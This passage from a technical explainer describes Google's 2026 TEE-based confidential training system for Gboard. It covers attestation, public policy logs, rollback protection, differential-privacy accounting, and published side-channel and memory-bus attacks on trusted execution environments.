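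2. It checks that the access policy is in the log.
3. It encrypts its training data, ties the data to the policy and uploads it.
4. When training begins, a "root" machine attests itself to the key service, which releases the decryption keys only if the machine's software matches the policy.
5. The root machine runs the Python program. It attests "worker" machines before sharing any work with them over encrypted connections.
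6. The program releases versions of the model with noise added.

The operator still stores the uploads, schedules the work and moves files between machines, but it handles only ciphertext. If it edits the Python program, the program no longer matches the policy attached to the data, and the root machine will not run it.

The log gives everyone the same list. Without it, Google could show one phone a policy that nobody else ever saw. But a log operator could still try to show different logs to different readers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that catching this takes someone other than the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare their copies.

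### Preventing repeated rounds

An operator that can't read the data might still run the approved program more than once, without altering its code. Suppose the program releases a sum of 50 with noise of standard deviation 10. If the operator could run it 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 1. The operator could also run the program with and without one person's upload and subtract the results.

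A rollback attack resets a machine to an earlier state and runs it again. The key service prevents this by storing a record of each program's progress. The root machine can release a result only if it updates this record in the same step.

Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model after every tenth. If it crashes in round 206, the operator may restart it from any state saved after rounds 200 to 205. The operator can't go back further, because the program would then release the round 200 model a second time, with different noise.

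The progress records and the decryption keys are in the same database, which exists only in the memory of several TEEs. An operator that restarted all the TEEs to wipe the records would also destroy the keys needed to read the uploads.

In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined earlier federated systems that combine updates inside a TEE without such protection. They found that an attacker who controls the surrounding software could extract individual updates without seeing into the TEE. The attacker controls which messages reach the TEE and which saved state it loads. Some systems wait a fixed time and then combine whatever updates have arrived, so withholding all but one makes the sum a single client's update. In systems that use the robust rule Krum, which keeps only one update, repeating the round with different clients can reveal whose update it kept.

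Their remedy spreads the server over several TEEs that keep a joint record, and more than one machine must confirm which updates arrived. Google's key service provides similar protection against rollback. Its design does not stop an operator from withholding uploads, but the noise limits what the operator can learn by doing so. The operator could still bias the model. Wu and colleagues simulated a server that repeatedly excluded clients with pictures of trucks, and the resulting model was bad at recognising trucks.

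### Which insider powers disappear

| What an insider could do in earlier systems | In the 2026 system |
|---|---|
| Read one client's update | Phones send no updates, and only TEEs can decrypt their data |
| Fill a round with fake clients to isolate a real one | Still possible, but the program adds the full noise whoever else takes part |
| Send clients an altered model, or different models | Phones no longer train a model, and individual gradients stay inside TEEs |
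| Leave out the noise or change the code unseen | Requires a new policy in the public log, or a break in the hardware |
| Repeat a round with fresh noise | The key service's records prevent it |
| Choose whose data to include | Partly remains, because the operator can withhold uploads |

The most important change concerns fake clients. With distributed noise, an isolated phone was protected only by its own small share of the noise. In the 2026 system, a program that the operator can't alter adds all of the noise, enough to protect a phone even if every other upload were fake. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which first set out this architecture, explicitly required this.

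The same noise limits what an attacker could extract by supplying a starting model that contains data traps. Such traps can push leakage close to the theoretical limit, so the size of the guarantee matters more than it would if attackers had only ordinary methods.

### More phones and a smaller privacy budget

Google had trained Gboard models with formal guarantees since 2022, as Xu and Zhang describe, but the old system could use a phone only while it was idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model, over 3,000 training rounds with 6,500 phones in each.

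| | Old system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones whose data the model used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time spent training or collecting | 38 days of training | About 6 days of collecting, then training |
| Average uses of each phone's data | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The last row follows from the others, since 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each make 19.5 million places. In the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but 20.5 million of them never received any work and another 6.5 million received some and never finished it. Interruptions became rare in the new system because encrypting and uploading a file takes much less time than training.

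Using each phone less often also reduces the noise needed for a given guarantee. Google states the guarantee in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which limits how the *privacy loss* is distributed. For a result $o$, this loss is

$$\ell(o) = \ln \frac{P(A(D) = o)}{P(A(D') = o)}$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data with one phone's contribution and $D'$ the data without it. (For continuous results, probability densities replace the probabilities.) A large loss means that the result is strong evidence that the phone took part. Pure differential privacy requires the loss never to exceed $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise can't meet that requirement, because very rare draws give an arbitrarily large loss. A procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every such pair of datasets and every $\alpha > 1$,

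$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{(\alpha-1)\,\ell(o)}\right] \le \rho\,\alpha$$

with $o$ drawn from $A(D)$. Roughly, large losses must be at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve with mean $\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. If one phone can shift a sum by at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation 2, then $\rho = 1/(2 \times 2^2) = 0.125$. Values of $\rho$ add up over separate releases, which makes a long training run easy to account for.

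A standard formula converts $\rho$ into the more familiar measure:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the best English model from the new system had $\rho = 0.215$. The model it would replace had $\rho = 0.641$ when Daly and colleagues recalculated it for the same noise method. With $\delta = 10^{-10}$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 23, so the formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 4.7$ for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. Because $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with the square root of $\rho$, cutting $\rho$ to about a third reduces $\varepsilon$ by less than half.

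The 2023 Gboard figures, such as $\varepsilon = 4.49$ for $\rho = 0.25$, fit a tighter conversion that is exact for Gaussian noise. That conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.1 for the new model and 7.5 for the old one. By the same conversion, a membership inference attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate could detect at most about 5% of participating phones from the new model, compared with 12% from the old one.

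People typed equally fast with both models and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about equally often. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a separate comparison on an English model, the gain in privacy came from having each phone contribute fewer times and further apart. After 5,000 rounds, a phone in the old system could have contributed up to eight times, as little as 561 rounds apart. In the new system, the limit was three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For $\rho = 0.232$, the old system would have needed almost twice as much noise (a multiplier of 9.54 instead of 5.16).

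So far Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current language models. Larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the TEEs.

### Somebody has to read the programs

A phone checks only that a policy is in the log, so it would accept a published program that added no noise. Eichner and colleagues accept this possibility and rely on users or auditors to notice a bad policy. The log makes misconduct visible, but possibly only after the program has processed the data.

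Reading the code takes some expertise. The noise formula that left clients almost unprotected in experiments by You and colleagues came from published systems, where anyone could have read it. An auditor of Google's programs has to check the clipping, the noise, the calculation of $\rho$ and the underlying software.

An auditor also can't determine the final guarantee in advance. The program sets its noise level after counting the phones that have uploaded data, so the policy a phone accepts when it uploads contains only an upper limit. In the sample policy that Daly and colleagues print, the program stops if $\rho$ would exceed 0.58, or $\varepsilon \approx 7.9$ by the formula above.

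The operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses. The stated guarantee already accounts for this, but the same noise would support a smaller $\rho$ if the operator couldn't tell which phones were in a round. To hide this, Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads inside the TEEs, or requesting more than a round needs and using only some of them.

Expiry dates are harder to verify. The key service deletes its keys after a set time, 30 days in one of Daly and colleagues' examples, but it has to get the time from the operator's machines. An operator that wants more data has a reason to keep the clock accurate, because the service deletes keys early if the clock is too far ahead, and phones refuse new keys if it is too far behind. An operator that already has enough data might stop the clock to keep the service from deleting old keys. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that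 outsiders can't verify the deletion.

The attestation checks run on the phone in a client library that Google also wrote, so a user has to trust that the installed version performs them. Inspecting software on a phone takes substantial effort, as Daly and colleagues say of their old system.

### What the host can see from outside

A TEE encrypts memory but doesn't hide which parts a program uses, or when. These indirect signals are called side channels. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) measures them on AMD's SEV-SNP. The paper appeared at a security conference in February 2026, and most of the team works at Google.

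The attacker in the study controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host computer. The attacker can see memory use in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and in finer detail through the processor's cache, and can also submit fake data. A data centre's operator would have this access, as would an employee with full control of a host machine, and neither would need to touch the hardware.

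One of Zhang and colleagues' targets was the code Google had deployed to discover new words for Gboard. That code counts how often each word appears, adds noise, and releases only the common ones. The published result is differentially private, but the program takes longer when the list contains one more distinct word. An attacker who fills the list with copies of one word can tell, by timing the program, whether the target's entry was the same word or a different one. In a simplified version of the code, the researchers could distinguish the two cases every time.

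They then tried a harder task, in which the target had visited one of 1,000 popular websites. The attack always detected whether the site was among 301 that might reveal the user's country or language. When it was, the attack identified the exact site much more often than guessing would.

Adding a random number of dummy entries hid the signal in one stage of the program with little overhead, about 200 dummies on average. The other stage still leaked through its pattern of memory use, because the dummies hid only the number of entries.

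Zhang and colleagues did not test neural network training. Much of the arithmetic in training runs in the same order whatever the data, but a language model also looks up a list of numbers for each word, and the location of that list in memory depends on the word. These lookups could leak the words in a phone's upload unless the software hides which locations it reads.

Code that leaks on purpose is a bigger problem. In another test, Zhang and colleagues wrote a custom function for one of Google's advertising services and had it signal users' data to the host through its memory use. It sent 497,000 bits per second, enough for about 60 texts of 1,000 characters each.

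Google's training system also allows private code, provided that it processes each user's data separately. Auditors can see where the published program calls this code but can't read it. The guarantee for the released model still holds because clipping and noise are applied afterwards, but it doesn't cover side channels. An operator that writes the private code and controls the host could use that code to leak data to the host through a side channel. This is the weakest point in the design that doesn't involve tampering with hardware, and it doesn't affect workloads whose code is all public.

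Intel, AMD and Arm exclude leaks through caches and memory pages from their TEEs' security guarantees, which leaves software developers to prevent them. The maintainers of the three projects that Zhang and colleagues tested acknowledged the findings and said they were working on stronger protection. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) analyse similar problems in Intel's hardware. Cheu and colleagues state that Google's system doesn't yet protect against side channels.

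### Attacks on the memory itself

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device between the processor and a memory module. All three exploit the fact that server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone watching the connection can learn from repetitions.

| Attack | Memory type | TEEs affected | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
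| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access to the server |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the operating system |

SGX is an older Intel design that isolates a single program. Google's system uses the other two, and TEE.fail affects both.

The Battering RAM device cost $50 to build, according to SecurityWeek, and TEE.fail takes less than $1,000 of second-hand parts. Eichner and colleagues had excluded physical attacks from their design because these needed great sophistication and had no known remedy, but the first reason is now much weaker.

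The Hacker News (2025) reports that the WireTap researchers extracted attestation keys, and the TEE.fail researchers did the same on newer Intel machines. A stolen key is worse than a leak from one machine, because the attacker can use it to sign false statements about what software a computer is running. A fake root machine could then get decryption keys from Google's key service. The service could reduce this danger by accepting only particular processors, but that wouldn't help if the attacker's key came from one of them.

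The chip makers say they never promised to stop these attacks. Intel (2025) considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the protection its memory encryption offers and does not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It says an optional integrity check on newer chips gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the attack of that name. AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

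Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers published the enclaves' limits in advance, so they haven't broken a promise, but the objection is right about Google's use of the technology. A company that rents servers can at least choose a provider with good physical security. Phone users are asked to rely on TEEs because they can't trust the operator, and if the operator also owns the data centre, it has physical access to the servers.

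Intel recommends that users find out who physically controls a machine, which its owner can prove during attestation. For a hospital consortium, this suggests running the TEEs at a company that none of the members controls and that has no interest in the data.

### Raw data in one place

The old system exposed updates gradually. In the Japanese comparison, it processed about 79 rounds a day, so an insider who could read the server's memory for one day would have seen updates from about half a million phones. In the new system, someone who defeated the TEEs just as training began could, in the worst case, decrypt data from 17.8 million phones, about 35 times as many. They would also get more from each phone. Suliman and Leith could recover most of the typed words from a keyboard update and reconstruct sentences with high fidelity, especially after many passes of local training, but they could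 not recover words outside the dictionary. An upload of training text may contain those words too, and a thief could read it directly.

However, a successful attack is now much harder. For models without secure aggregation, an insider previously had only to get past Google's internal controls and read an ordinary server's memory. An employee with that access now finds ciphertext. Boenisch and colleagues imagined two or three employees approving a malicious change. That change would now appear in a public log, and to avoid the log the employees would need someone who controls the host machines or can get into the machine room.

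The choice between the new system and the old one with secure aggregation is less clear. If the server only reads what it receives, secure aggregation protects individual updates even when all of the server's hardware is compromised, because the masks come from the phones. The new system has no such protection if its hardware is compromised. But secure aggregation fails if the operator fills the round with fake clients, which leaves no public trace, and the new system handles that attack well. A single company runs Gboard and fully controls who takes part, so fake clients seem the more serious threat, at least as long as physical attacks require someone to open a server.

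Google researchers Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect more side channels to be discovered and argue that data should stay safe even if a TEE fails. Their system for collecting statistics from Android phones runs a new form of secure aggregation inside TEEs. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and small groups of phones help decrypt only the noisy total, so no individual's data is readable on a server, even inside the TEE.

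That protocol computes sums, so something else must first compute a gradient for each person's data. Phones could do this, as they used to, and send the gradients through the new protocol. Google would then have two barriers instead of one, but it would lose some of the benefit of moving the training to its servers, because phones would again have to finish the work before being unplugged.
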